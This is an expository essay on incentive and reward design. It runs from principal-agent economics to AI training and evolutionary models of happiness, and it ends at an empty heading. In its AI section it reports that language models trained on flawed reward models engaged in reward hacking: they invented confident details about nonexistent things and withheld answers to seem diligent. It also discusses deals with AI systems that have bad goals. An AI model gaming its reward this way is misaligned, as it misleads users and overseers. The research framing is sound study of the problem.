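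Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this is right. Their agent has two tasks, each with its own measure, and knows which task is easier for it, but the principal does not. If the principal publishes any linear scheme, or even lets the agent choose from several, it cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. In their alternative, the principal announces two schemes, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random after the agent has done the work.

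Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between reading and arithmetic, and each hour adds one point to that subject's score. A coin toss will decide whether the school pays £3 a point for reading and £1 for arithmetic, or the reverse. A teacher who spends all ten hours on reading gets £30 or £10, while one who divides the time equally gets £20 either way. Average pay is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to cover both subjects, even if reading is slightly easier to teach.

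For any random scheme, some published scheme gets the same total effort with less risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better overall unless three conditions hold: the agent knows something about the tasks that the principal does not, the agent dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks, and the principal needs balanced effort strongly enough. Even then, a random scheme is sure to be better only in some cases, such as when the agent finds one task only slightly easier than the other, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures have little noise.

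Secrecy of this kind evens out effort only among tasks the designer measures. It would not help the builder's customer, because a random choice between rewards for speed and punctuality pays nothing for care. It also has no effect on an agent that maximises expected reward, because tossing a coin to decide which task pays £3 and which pays £1 is, for that agent, the same as paying £2 for each.

### Applying the theory to AI systems

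Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's ideas to AI. They argue that reward hacking is unavoidable whatever the method of training, and they start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an answer has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
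4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, such as computing time, to divide among the dimensions.
5. If the agent uses tools such as a search engine, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do at least some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

The proofs also need an assumption about what the agent wants. Let vᵢ be the true value of dimension i and pᵢ the reward for it. The agent behaves as if dimension i were worth

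λpᵢ + (1 − λ)vᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)vᵢ if it does not

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, and 1 − λ is how far the agent has adopted the designer's goal.

The main proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out, and so achieves less than it could. For example, suppose clarity and accuracy are each worth 1 per unit, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only clarity. With λ = ½ and a reward of 1, the agent treats clarity as worth 1 and accuracy as worth ½. It therefore spends 80% of its effort on clarity, although an equal split would be best, and loses about 5% of the possible value.

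Wang and Huang then define a distortion index, Dᵢ, as the weight the agent puts on a dimension divided by that dimension's true value. In the example, it is 1 for clarity and ½ for accuracy. They suggest that a developer could calculate the index from the reward model, the program that scores the answers, and find the weak points before training.

The main proposition follows from its assumptions, but several of the larger conclusions do not. Distortion comes from leaving some dimensions out of the reward altogether, which is a stronger assumption than the second axiom. The axiom alone is not enough, because a single score that added up every dimension with the right weights would have only one dimension, and an agent that maximised it would still do what the designer wanted.

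Wang and Huang's model also omits the benefits of a reward. Its agent always uses all its effort and already cares about the goal to some extent. If the rewards shrink towards zero, the agent's weights become proportional to the true values and it divides its effort perfectly, so the best strength of reward in this model is zero. In the teacher's case, the reward distorted how effort was divided but also increased the total. In AI training, a reward can teach an AI system to do things it could not do before.

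Two corollaries about the index are also not always correct. According to one, the agent puts too little effort into a measured dimension if its index is below 1. But if the reward for clarity in the example falls to ½, the index for clarity is 0.75 and the agent still puts 69% of its effort into clarity, because effort that leaves accuracy can only go there. The other corollary ranks effort by the index, which works only if all the dimensions have the same true value. The index can still show which dimensions get less than their fair share if one compares the dimensions with each other rather than with 1. The software package *reward-lens* (2026) offers a distortion index based on the paper, but it instead calculates how poorly a set of test questions covers each dimension.

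The paper claims that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools, but the danger of adding tools depends on how far the agent has taken on the designer's goal, which the axioms don't specify. Wang and Huang are right that the share of quality dimensions developers evaluate will shrink unless their budget grows as fast as the number of dimensions, since ten tools with all their pairs have 55 dimensions and twenty tools have 210. But they also assume that a smaller share means a larger loss, which their own model contradicts. In the clarity example, covering one dimension out of two loses 5% of the possible value, while covering one out of a hundred loses only 0.5%, because the agent's own concern for the goal guides nearly all its effort. If the agent had no such concern (λ = 1), covering one in a hundred would lose 90%.

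There is experimental support for the more modest idea that a model produces what it is rewarded for. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (one to two billion parameters) against two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, and the trained models did not become more likely to do so.

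Accuracy, which neither reward covered, got worse, as Wang and Huang's proposition would predict. One model answered 41% of the factual questions correctly before this training, and 35% or 21% afterwards, depending on the reward. But overall quality, as scored by two stronger reward models, rose and then levelled off rather than falling, so much of the later training on these flawed rewards was wasted.

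### What plays the part of risk aversion in training

Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a language model towards higher expected reward, which corresponds to r = 0. The model therefore needs no compensation for uncertain reward, as a risk-averse employee would for uncertain pay. With r = 0, the formula for the best strength becomes f·g/|g|², and only distortion limits how strongly the measure should be rewarded.

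Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, which plays the same role as the cost of effort. If the penalty is β times ½|a|², where a is now the change in behaviour, the model settles at a = (s/β)·g, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The results from Wang, Du and colleagues roughly fit this. By the end of training, quality had fallen from its peak by at most 0.007 standard deviations with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.05, and by 0.067 with a penalty of 0.001, though the last figure comes from a single exploratory run.

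Noise still matters, for a reason that has nothing to do with the model's preferences. Training estimates from a limited batch of examples which way to adjust the model. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive the best size of step for a given batch:

best step = |D|² / (D·HD + tr(HΣ)/B)

D is the true direction of improvement, H is the curvature (how quickly the slope changes), Σ is the noise in a single example, and B is the number of examples in the batch. This formula has the same form as the one for the strength of reward, with tr(HΣ)/B, the noise multiplied by the curvature, replacing rσ². Here too, going beyond twice the best value can leave the designer worse off than doing nothing.

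The comparison with employment is limited because a developer can shrink the noise term by using larger batches, while an employer can do little about a teacher's dislike of risk. This noise includes the choice of examples as well as random errors by the grader. Small steps also average it out over time, so it mainly slows training. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the direction that raises the reward, but that does not help if the reward is distorted.

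An experiment with audits shows that noise in training does not act like risk aversion. Wang, Du and colleagues audited a random share of a model's answers during training. They replaced the usual reward for each audited answer with the score from the two stronger reward models, minus a penalty if the usual reward had been much too high. They varied the chance of an audit but kept the expected penalty the same. A risk-neutral agent should respond equally to a 2% chance of a penalty of 50 and a 20% chance of a penalty of 5, while a risk-averse agent should be deterred more by the rare, large penalty.

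Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Other language models compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The trained model won 66.6% of the comparisons without audits, 67.2% with rare, severe audits, and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones. This seems to be partly because a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. Frequent audits also supply more of the better scores, which could explain some of the difference. At an audit rate of 5%, using the better scores without any fines raised the win rate to 68.0%.

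Developers can also train a model to be risk-averse in the ordinary sense. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of an agent with the same form of risk aversion as Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and trained four language models to act on it. Such an agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. After training, two Gemma models behaved almost as they did when shown the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. The training is meant to make it cheaper to strike deals with an AI system that has bad goals, since a risk-averse system would settle for a modest, reliable payment rather than gamble on rebellion.

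This kind of risk aversion affects what a model chooses when it is offered money or computing time, but not how training responds to a noisy reward. The term rσ² could therefore apply literally to a finished model that works for payment, and secret schemes might then have some effect on it. During training, the reason for a weak reward is distortion, and developers can deal with noise by adjusting the step size and batch size.

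## Shaping the reward for an agent that cannot perceive small differences

A linear reward suits an agent that notices every difference in expected reward, but most agents miss small ones. Someone looking for fruit may know which valley is best but not which of two trees there is slightly more promising. If a good choice and the best choice lead to nearly the same expected reward, this person will often settle for the good one. A steeper reward would make the difference easier to perceive. But if the reward is bounded above and below, it cannot be steep everywhere, so the designer has to choose where to make it steep.

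Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the problem to setting the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high for the voltage, the needle hardly moves. If it is too low, the needle sticks at the top of the scale. Either way, the user learns little about the voltage.

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, worked out the best reward for an agent that cannot perceive small differences. Their designer is natural selection, their agent is a hunter-gatherer, and the reward is happiness. In their basic model, the best reward has only two values and jumps from the lower to the higher at a single level of output.

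### The model

The agent first observes the state of the world, s, such as where the fruit and the dangers are. It then chooses an action, x, such as climbing a particular tree, and obtains an output

y = E[y | x, s] + z

The noise, z, is luck that occurs after the agent chooses an action. Its distribution is the same for every action, with a mean of zero and a single peak at zero, like a normal distribution. The agent knows how likely each action is to produce each output.

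The agent then receives a reward V(y), which depends on the output and not directly on the action. This leaves the agent free to use what it knows about today's conditions. The reward never falls as output rises, because an agent that could gain by having less fruit would throw some away.

The model has two limits:

1. The reward must lie between 0 and 1.
2. The agent cannot rank two actions if their expected rewards differ by e or less.

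The agent therefore cannot tell the best action from any other whose expected reward is within e of the highest. Rayo and Becker call all these actions the satisficing set and assume that the agent picks from it at random.

Actions can differ in countless ways, so it helps to put them all on one scale. An action's efficiency, φ, is its expected output as a fraction of the way from the worst possible action to the best:

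φ = (expected output − worst expected output) / (best expected output − worst expected output)

If the worst tree yields 4 baskets of fruit on average and the best yields 8, a tree that yields 6 has an efficiency of 0.5. In the basic model, the state affects which tree is best but not how much the best tree yields.

A more efficient action makes high outputs more likely, so its expected reward is higher. The satisficing set therefore contains every action whose efficiency is between some minimum, φ_min, and 1. The designer wants φ_min to be as high as possible, because raising it removes the worst actions from the set.

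### Why both limits matter

Suppose first that the agent perceives differences of any size, so e = 0. Any reward that rises with output then leads it to the best action. A reward that rose only from 0.500 to 0.501 would work as well as one that used the whole range, so the bounds do no harm. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) points out that the designer can squeeze the reward into any range as long as better options still get more.

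Now suppose that e is 0.1 but the reward has no bounds. Let the expected output equal φ, and let the reward be V = cy. The expected reward is then cφ, and the worst action that the agent accepts has an efficiency of

φ_min = 1 − e/c

This is 0.9 if c is 1 and 0.999 if c is 100. The designer can always improve a reward by making it steeper, so no reward is best, and a straight line can do as well as the designer likes.

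The shape of the reward matters only when both limits apply. In that case, only the size of e relative to the range of the reward matters. A reward between 0 and 10 with a perception limit of 0.1 is equivalent to one between 0 and 1 with a limit of 0.01, so using 0 and 1 as the bounds is only a choice of units.

### Deriving the best reward

Let φ* be the highest φ_min that any reward within the bounds can achieve. Under the best reward, an action with efficiency φ* (the marginal action) is only just in the satisficing set, so its expected reward is exactly e below that of the best action.

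The first step is to show that the best reward also makes the gap between these two expected rewards,

E[V | 1] − E[V | φ*]

as large as possible. Suppose some other reward produced a gap larger than e. The agent could then tell the marginal action from the best one, and its satisficing set would start somewhere above φ*. But φ* is already the highest starting point that any reward can achieve, so no such reward exists.

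This turns a hard problem into an easy one. Write f(y | φ) for the probability density of output y after an action with efficiency φ. The gap is then

∫ V(y) × [f(y | 1) − f(y | φ*)] dy

Each output contributes to this total separately. Where the bracket is positive, the best action produces that output more often than the marginal action does, and the designer should set V to its maximum, 1. Where the bracket is negative, the designer should set V to 0.

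It remains to find where the bracket changes sign. The two density curves have the same shape, and each peaks at its action's expected output. To the right of both peaks, the curve for the best action is higher because its peak is closer. To the left of both, the curve for the marginal action is higher for the same reason. Between the peaks, one curve rises while the other falls, so they cross exactly once. The best reward is therefore a single step at the crossing point, t:

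V(y) = 1 if y ≥ t

V(y) = 0 if y < t

The gap equals the area by which one curve exceeds the other, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two distributions. No reward between 0 and 1 can produce a larger gap.

### A worked example

Suppose the expected output equals the efficiency, so it runs from 0 to 1. Output can be negative if the agent uses more food on the trip than it finds. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and e is 0.1.

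Two normal curves with the same spread cross halfway between their peaks. The threshold is therefore t = (1 + φ*)/2. Let h be the distance from the threshold to either peak, so h = (1 − φ*)/2. The best action earns the reward unless its luck is worse than −h, and the marginal action earns it only if its luck is better than h. If p is the probability that luck falls between 0 and h, then

chance of reward for the best action = 0.5 + p

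chance of reward for the marginal action = 0.5 − p

The gap is 2p, and it has to equal 0.1, so p is 0.05. According to a table of the normal distribution, luck falls between 0 and 0.1257 with a probability of 0.05. Hence h = 0.1257, and

φ* = 1 − 2 × 0.1257 = 0.749

t = 1 − 0.1257 = 0.874

With the best possible reward, the agent accepts anything with an efficiency above about 0.75.

A straight-line reward, by contrast, could rise from 0 at an output of −3 to 1 at an output of 4. This range extends three standard deviations of luck below the worst expected output and three above the best, so almost every output that occurs gets a different reward. The slope is 1/7, so expected output must differ by about 0.7 for expected reward to differ by 0.1, and the agent accepts any expected output above 0.30.

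A step in the wrong place can be even worse. With a threshold of 3, the best action earns the reward only if its luck is better than 2, which has a probability of 0.0228. The worst action needs luck better than 3, which has a probability of 0.0013. The difference is about 0.021, well below 0.1, so the agent cannot tell any action from any other, just as a voltmeter whose range is too high cannot show small differences in voltage.

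| Reward | Expected reward of the best action | Worst efficiency accepted | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 0.874 (the best) | 0.55 | 0.749 | 0.87 |
| Step at 1 | 0.50 | 0.747 | 0.87 |
| Line from 0 to 1, flat outside it | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Line from −3 to 4, flat outside it | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Step at 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |

The averages assume that the agent is equally likely to choose any efficiency in its satisficing set. If there are many more mediocre trees than excellent ones, an agent that picks a tree at random will do worse.

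The third row shows that the reward does not have to be an exact step. A line that rises from 0 to 1 over the range of expected outputs, and is flat elsewhere, does almost as well. The line from −3 to 4 does badly because most of its rise is over outputs that give little information about which good action the agent chose.

Reducing the noise helps even though the agent does not mind risk. Rewarding the average of four independent outputs from the same action would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.5. The same calculation then gives h = 0.5 × 0.1257 = 0.063, and the worst accepted efficiency rises from about 0.75 to 1 − 0.126 = 0.87.

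For small e, there is a convenient approximation. The width of the satisficing set under the best step is about

1 − φ* ≈ 2.5 × σ × e

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the noise thus does the same good as halving the perception limit or doubling the range of the reward. For a straight line, the width is e times the range of outputs that the line covers, which was 7 in the example. The step works like a line that covers only 2.5 standard deviations of output.

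The approximation also shows that the shape of the reward matters little when e is small. If e is 0.001, the agent accepts efficiencies down to 0.9975 with the best step and 0.993 with the line from −3 to 4. At the other extreme, no reward can create a gap larger than 0.38 between the best and worst actions in the example, which a step at 0.5 achieves. An agent that cannot perceive a difference of 0.38 will therefore choose at random under any reward.

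### The step as a statistical test

Rayo and Becker point out that the step works like a test of a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the agent took the best action, and the alternative is that it took the marginal one. The evidence is the likelihood ratio,

f(y | φ*) / f(y | 1)

which compares how likely the output is under each. If the ratio is above 1, the output favours the marginal action and the agent gets nothing.

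In the example, an output of 1 is only 3% more likely after the best action than after the marginal one, while an output of 5 is 2.8 times as likely. Both outputs earn the full reward despite this difference in the strength of the evidence. Any cut in the reward for an output of 1 would lower the expected reward of the best action slightly more than that of the marginal action, and so would narrow the gap between them.

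A scientific test usually has a low chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, but this one withholds the reward from the best action 45% of the time and gives it to the marginal action just as often. The gap in expected reward between the two actions is 1 minus the sum of these error rates, or 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Maximizing the gap is therefore the same as minimizing the total error.

An agent that always acts perfectly fails to get the reward almost half the time. A poor choice and bad luck reduce output in the same way, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. But the agent chooses by its expected reward, which Robson and Samuelson note changes smoothly with the action even though the reward itself is all or nothing.

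As the agent's perception improves, the marginal action gets closer to the best one, and the threshold between them moves towards the output expected from the best action. In the example, the threshold is 0.874 when e is 0.1 and 0.987 when e is 0.01. In the limit, as e approaches 0, the threshold is 1 and the agent chooses the best action.

The step belongs at the output expected from the best action, where the density curve peaks. If the agent's expected output falls by a small amount δ, its chance of missing the threshold rises by δ times the height of the density curve at the threshold, so the agent loses the most expected reward when the threshold is at the peak. There the expected reward falls by 0.4 for each unit of expected output lost, compared with 0.14 for the line from −3 to 4. An agent with perfect perception would do equally well under any increasing reward, but if its perception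 is even slightly flawed, a step at the peak is best.

### Limits on reward and perception

Both limits have some support. For the bounds, Robson and Samuelson cite research on electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. The neurons' response rises roughly in proportion to the stimulation at first, but eventually levels off. For the perception limit, Rayo and Becker cite an experiment in which people judged which of two weights was heavier. As the weights became more similar, the share of correct answers fell towards a half. Neither finding gives the size of e relative to the range of happiness, which determines how much a step would improve on a gentler reward.

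Evolution could have produced stronger feelings or sharper perception, but Rayo and Becker argue that both are likely to require extra energy. Once widening the range of happiness takes a lot of energy, natural selection will favour individuals who make better use of the range they have. This argument explains why some bounds remain but not where they are. The step is the best reward for any finite range, so the argument does not need to locate the bounds.

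Perception could also be modeled as failing more gradually, since people do not rank two options perfectly until the difference falls to e and then guess. In an earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (2004), Rayo and Becker do this by adding a small random error to the agent's estimate of each option's expected reward, and the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate. To prevent mistakes, the designer again needs expected reward to fall as fast as possible around the best action. As the errors become small, the best reward is the same step.

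The same draft shows that the step can be right for an agent with perfect perception if effort reduces the agent's utility. The agent chooses its effort to maximise expected reward minus this loss, and the reward must again lie between 0 and 1. The agent works harder when expected reward rises more steeply with effort, and a step at the expected output makes that rise steepest. An employer could therefore have a reason to use a single bonus target if workers do not mind risk and the employer can neither fine them nor pay more than a fixed sum. The argument holds only if returns to effort diminish quickly enough that workers would not prefer a very different level of effort.

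The assumption that e is the same at every level of reward matters more. Robson and Samuelson say that a limit proportional to the best expected fitness the agent can achieve would be more realistic, but would not substantially change the analysis. They are right as long as the designer cannot alter the limit by changing the reward. But for many senses, the smallest noticeable difference is roughly a fixed percentage of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will usually fail to tell 1,000 grams from 1,005. If reward works this way, the designer can make small differences easier to perceive by lowering the expected reward.

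Suppose the agent fails to notice any difference smaller than a fifth of the best action's expected reward. With the step at 0.874, the best action has an expected reward of 0.55, so the agent accepts anything above 0.44, which means efficiencies down to 0.72. With the step at 3, the best action has an expected reward of only 0.0228, so the agent accepts anything above 0.0182, which means efficiencies down to 0.91. The step at 3, which was useless before, is now much better than the step at 0.874, and an even higher step would be better still. The argument for rewarding about half of all good attempts therefore depends on the agent perceiving absolute differences in reward.

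### When extreme rewards are costly

In the basic model, a reward of 1 costs the designer no more than a reward of 0. But strong emotions may harm the body, and psychologists have compared happiness to blood sugar, which is healthiest at an intermediate level. In an appendix to the 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker therefore drop the fixed bounds and assume that any departure from a neutral level of happiness, V₀, has a cost of

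(1/n) × |V − V₀|ⁿ

If n is large, the penalty is almost zero for departures smaller than 1 and very large for departures larger than 1, so it works like a pair of bounds. If n is 2, the penalty rises more steadily.

The designer now wants expected reward to rise steeply at the best action but has to subtract the expected cost. Consider one output, y, above the threshold. Increasing the reward for it by a small amount raises the slope of expected reward in proportion to f_φ(y | 1), which is the rate at which a rise in efficiency makes this output more likely. It raises the expected cost in proportion to (V − V₀)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(y | 1). At the best reward, the two effects are equal:

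(V − V₀)ⁿ⁻¹ = f_φ(y | 1) / f(y | 1)

For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio on the right is simply y − t, the distance between the output and the threshold. The threshold is again the output expected from the best action. Hence

V − V₀ = (y − t)^(1/(n−1))

Outputs below the threshold lead to equal and opposite departures from the neutral level.

| Output above the threshold | V − V₀ if n = 2 | V − V₀ if n = 4 | V − V₀ if n = 14 |
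|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

With n = 2, the best reward is a straight line. With any larger n, it is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the threshold and flattens on both sides. As n increases, the curve approaches a step between −1 and 1. The strength of the evidence now affects the reward because producing strong feelings uses resources, so the designer should save them for especially informative outputs.

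An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a step. It resembles the value function in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people feel each further gain or loss less strongly the further they are from a reference point. Robson and Robalino also describe a 2014 experiment in which two monkeys chose between guaranteed amounts of juice and gambles. The monkeys' choices implied an S-shaped utility for juice, and their dopamine neurons responded to unexpected juice in a similar pattern.

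But this is weak evidence for the variant, because the S-shape comes from assuming that n is greater than 2. If n is between 1 and 2, the same formula gives a curve that is flat near the threshold and steepens with distance from it. With n = 1.5, for example, V − V₀ is the square of the distance. Nobody has derived the right n from the biology of emotion, and some rival models of perception also predict an S-shape.

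### When the designer does not know what is achievable

To set the threshold correctly, the designer has to know how much the best action yields. In the basic model this amount is fixed. If it varies and the designer can observe the changes, the threshold can move with it, though this raises separate questions about how to track the changes. Designing a reward is harder if only the agent knows how much is achievable.

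Rayo and Becker note that a single step gives agents little reason to choose well if they know in advance that the threshold is too easy or too hard to reach. When some agents know this, the designer should spread the slope of the reward over a wider range of output. Robson and Samuelson consider a case where the agent knows whether the harvest is good or bad but the reward cannot depend on this. They assume that conditions differ so much that each level of output can occur under only one of them. The best reward is then a staircase, with one step at the highest expected output for each condition. As the number of conditions grows, the staircase becomes nearly smooth.

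The height of each step is proportional to the square root of the probability of its condition. The reason is that a step of height h instead of 1 makes the satisficing set about 1/h times as wide. If two conditions have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the designer wants to minimise

p₁/h₁ + p₂/h₂, where h₁ + h₂ = 1

and the solution has h₁/h₂ = √(p₁/p₂).

For example, suppose the best action yields 1 on average in dry years and 11 in wet years, and four years in five are dry. The range between the worst and best actions is still 1 in every year. The dry-year step should take two thirds of the range of reward and the wet-year step one third. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and e is 0.01, the agent accepts efficiencies down to about 0.96 in dry years and 0.92 in wet ones. If the designer knew which kind of year it was, the lower limit would be 0.975 in both.

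The square-root rule holds only when the agent can perceive fairly small differences. With e = 0.1, the two steps would give an average efficiency of 0.77, assuming that every efficiency in the satisficing set is equally likely. A single step for dry years would give 0.80, even though the agent would get the reward in every wet year and so have no reason to choose well in those years. If the agent perceives only large differences, the designer may do best to focus on the most common conditions and ignore the rest.

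### When some options are riskier than others

The model also assumes that luck varies equally whatever the agent does. In the example, an ordinary action with an efficiency of 0.3 reaches the threshold of 0.874 only 28% of the time, so the agent easily rejects it in favour of the best action, which succeeds 55% of the time. But if another action had the same efficiency and its luck had a standard deviation of 5, it would reach the threshold 45% of the time. Its success rate would be just under 0.1 below that of the best action, so the agent could not tell the two apart.

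A step reward gives the agent the same amount however far its output falls below the threshold. This is why Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels instead recommend a straight-line reward for an agent that can gamble freely with its output. A designer who wants to use a step therefore has to know that the agent cannot easily make its results more variable.

The step requires high outputs to be relatively more likely after better actions. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this may often hold in nature because evolution also selects which things to reward. People enjoy sweetness but could have evolved to enjoy something else, and a measure that gives clear evidence of good choices makes a better reward. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that natural selection favoured measures for this reason.

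The case for a step also depends on timing, because the agent in the model makes one choice and only then learns how lucky it was. If it can adjust as its results come in, a step has the same weakness as the salesperson's monthly target. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, attribute the step to "simplifying and limiting assumptions", and these examples show how much it depends on them. The more general lesson is that a limited range of reward should go mainly to the outputs that distinguish good choices from the best. This still holds under changes such as when rewards take resources to provide or conditions are unknown.

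### Noise without distortion

The model treats the measure as the goal. Output y summarises things that helped people reproduce in the ancestral environment, such as food, health and the well-being of relatives, and the designer wants average output to be as high as possible. Measured output differs from what the agent's action would produce on average only because of luck, so the model covers noise but not distortion.

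Making the agent more precise can do harm if the measure is distorted. Suppose one action has an expected output of 1 but contributes only 0.5 to the real goal, while another has an expected output of 0.9 and contributes 0.9. With the best step and e = 0.1, the agent accepts any action with an expected output above 0.75, so it cannot tell the two apart and may choose either. If e falls to 0.01, it accepts only actions above 0.975 and never chooses the second, which serves the goal better. Reducing the noise to a tenth would have the same effect.

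## Placing the threshold and moving it as conditions change

A step reward works best when its threshold is set at the average output of the best action, but that output changes as fruit runs out, the weather turns or the agent gains skill. In the earlier example, expected output runs from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, and luck has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose better conditions add 3 to every output while the threshold stays at 1. The best action now earns the reward 99.9% of the time and the worst action 97.7% of the time. An agent that misses differences smaller than 0.1 cannot tell the actions apart, so it chooses at random and still gets the reward almost every time.

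The threshold therefore has to change with what the agent can achieve. Rayo and Becker work out how a designer can adjust it using the agent's past output and that of its peers. They assume that the agent faces a separate project each period and cares only about the reward for the current one, and that the perception limit e is close to zero.

### Using past output and peers' output

Suppose that changes in conditions last. Output on day t is the agent's efficiency plus the conditions, and the conditions are yesterday's plus a new random change:

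yₜ = φₜ + cₜ

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + zₜ

An agent that chose the best action yesterday produced 1 + cₜ₋₁. If it chooses the best action today, its expected output is the same. The best threshold is therefore yesterday's output, yₜ₋₁. Here are four days in the life of an agent that always acts perfectly:

| Day | Change in conditions | Output | Threshold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5 | – | – |
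| 2 | +2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 1 |

Six baskets of fruit earn nothing on day 3, although they would have earned the full reward on day 2. The agent's choices are equally good every day, so the reward depends only on whether conditions have just improved. As before, the agent can earn nothing because of either bad luck or a bad choice, and the reward is the same in both cases.

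The reward therefore also keeps returning to its average. If new changes are as likely to be good as bad, the agent has an even chance of the reward each day, however well it did before. A permanent improvement brings one good day and then becomes the standard. Rayo and Becker point out that many languages closely link the word for happiness to words for luck.

The threshold moves more slowly if changes fade. Suppose normal output is 1 and half of each change carries over to the next day. The best threshold is then ½yₜ₋₁ + ½, so after an output of 3 it rises only to 2. If nothing carries over, it stays at 1. The threshold is a forecast, so how quickly the agent should get used to a change depends on how long such changes usually last.

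Now suppose that nothing carries over, and that the weather affects everyone's output equally. In a large group whose members all choose well, individual luck cancels out and average output is 1 plus the effect of the weather, so the best threshold is the peers' average. The designer uses peers' output only to remove shared luck, as when a school compares its teachers, and doesn't care who comes first.

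Using the peers' average as the threshold, instead of a fixed number, can be a large improvement. Suppose shared luck has a standard deviation of 3, individual luck has a standard deviation of 1, and e is 0.1. With the best fixed threshold, the agent accepts efficiencies down to 0.21. With the peers' average, it accepts them only down to about 0.75. The comparison assumes that agents cannot affect one another's output. If they could, an agent might find it easier to spoil a neighbour's harvest than to improve its own.

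When shared luck combines with lasting individual changes, the best threshold is the agent's own past output plus the change in its peers' average:

threshold = yₜ₋₁ + (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)

Suppose someone gathered 6 baskets last year while their peers averaged 5, and a drought has cut the peers' average to 3 this year. The threshold is 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, so gathering 4.5 baskets earns the full reward even though that is fewer than last year.

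The formula also implies that people get used to their peers' success. Suppose your neighbours' average rises from 5 to 8 and stays there, while you keep producing 5. In the first year your threshold is 8 and you miss it. In the second year it returns to 5, because your neighbours have not improved further. Rayo and Becker suggest that a neighbour who has always been richer bothers you less than one who has recently overtaken you.

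### Holding back to lower the standard

An agent that looks ahead may produce less today because a good day raises tomorrow's threshold. Workers do the same when they avoid beating a quota for fear of getting a higher one, which economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose the threshold is yesterday's output, luck has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent cuts its efficiency by 0.1 for one day. Its chance of getting the reward falls by 0.04 today and rises by 0.04 tomorrow. If the agent values tomorrow's reward even slightly less than today's, it loses by making the cut. Rayo and Becker find that the agent gains from a small cut only if the threshold's weights on past outputs, discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. For example, if each change in conditions grows by a fifth the next day, the weight on yesterday's output is 1.2. An agent that discounts the future by a tenth per day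 then gets a sum of 1.08, so it gains from a small cut.

This condition covers only small cuts. A large cut can increase total reward even when a small one does not, because a single terrible day loses the agent at most half a reward on average. Suppose the agent drops from an efficiency of 1 to 0 and then climbs back by 0.1 a day. It loses 0.34 of a reward on the drop but gains 0.04 on each of the ten steps up, or 0.40 in total. A patient agent that repeats this cycle raises its average reward from 0.500 to 0.505 and halves its average efficiency. If the standard deviation of luck is only 0.25, the same cycle raises the average reward to 0.60, because with less noise each small improvement is more likely to clear the artificially low standard.

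The designer can keep the agent from holding back by basing the threshold on what the agent could have produced. Suppose someone could have gathered 6 baskets yesterday but chose to gather 5. A threshold based on yesterday's output would fall to 5, but one based on the underlying conditions would be 6, so the person would gain nothing by holding back.

This works for feelings, since people often know whether they did their best. Rayo and Becker describe a person who forms the most accurate expectation they can and then judges their success against it. An employer who sees only output cannot do the same, because they can't tell whether a worker held back or had bad luck. Comparing workers with their peers helps, unless they all agree to slow down.

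Another possible reason people don't hold back is that they don't foresee that their standards will change. Robson and Samuelson argue that evolution may have favored this lack of foresight. Their agent makes one choice in each of two periods, and the result of the first affects what it can achieve in the second. Moving the threshold between periods helps the agent make the second choice well, but an agent that anticipated the move would make the first choice badly. Evolution can reduce this conflict by giving the agent one reward function to guide the first choice (its decision utility) and a different one afterwards (its experienced utility).

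Robson and Samuelson apply this to a finding by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. Students in Michigan expected students in California to be happier, but the two groups reported similar satisfaction with life. Schkade and Kahneman called this an illusion. Robson and Samuelson show that such a mismatch can lead to the right decision about whether to move, although their model cannot establish that it does so in this case.

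### When the threshold is in the wrong place

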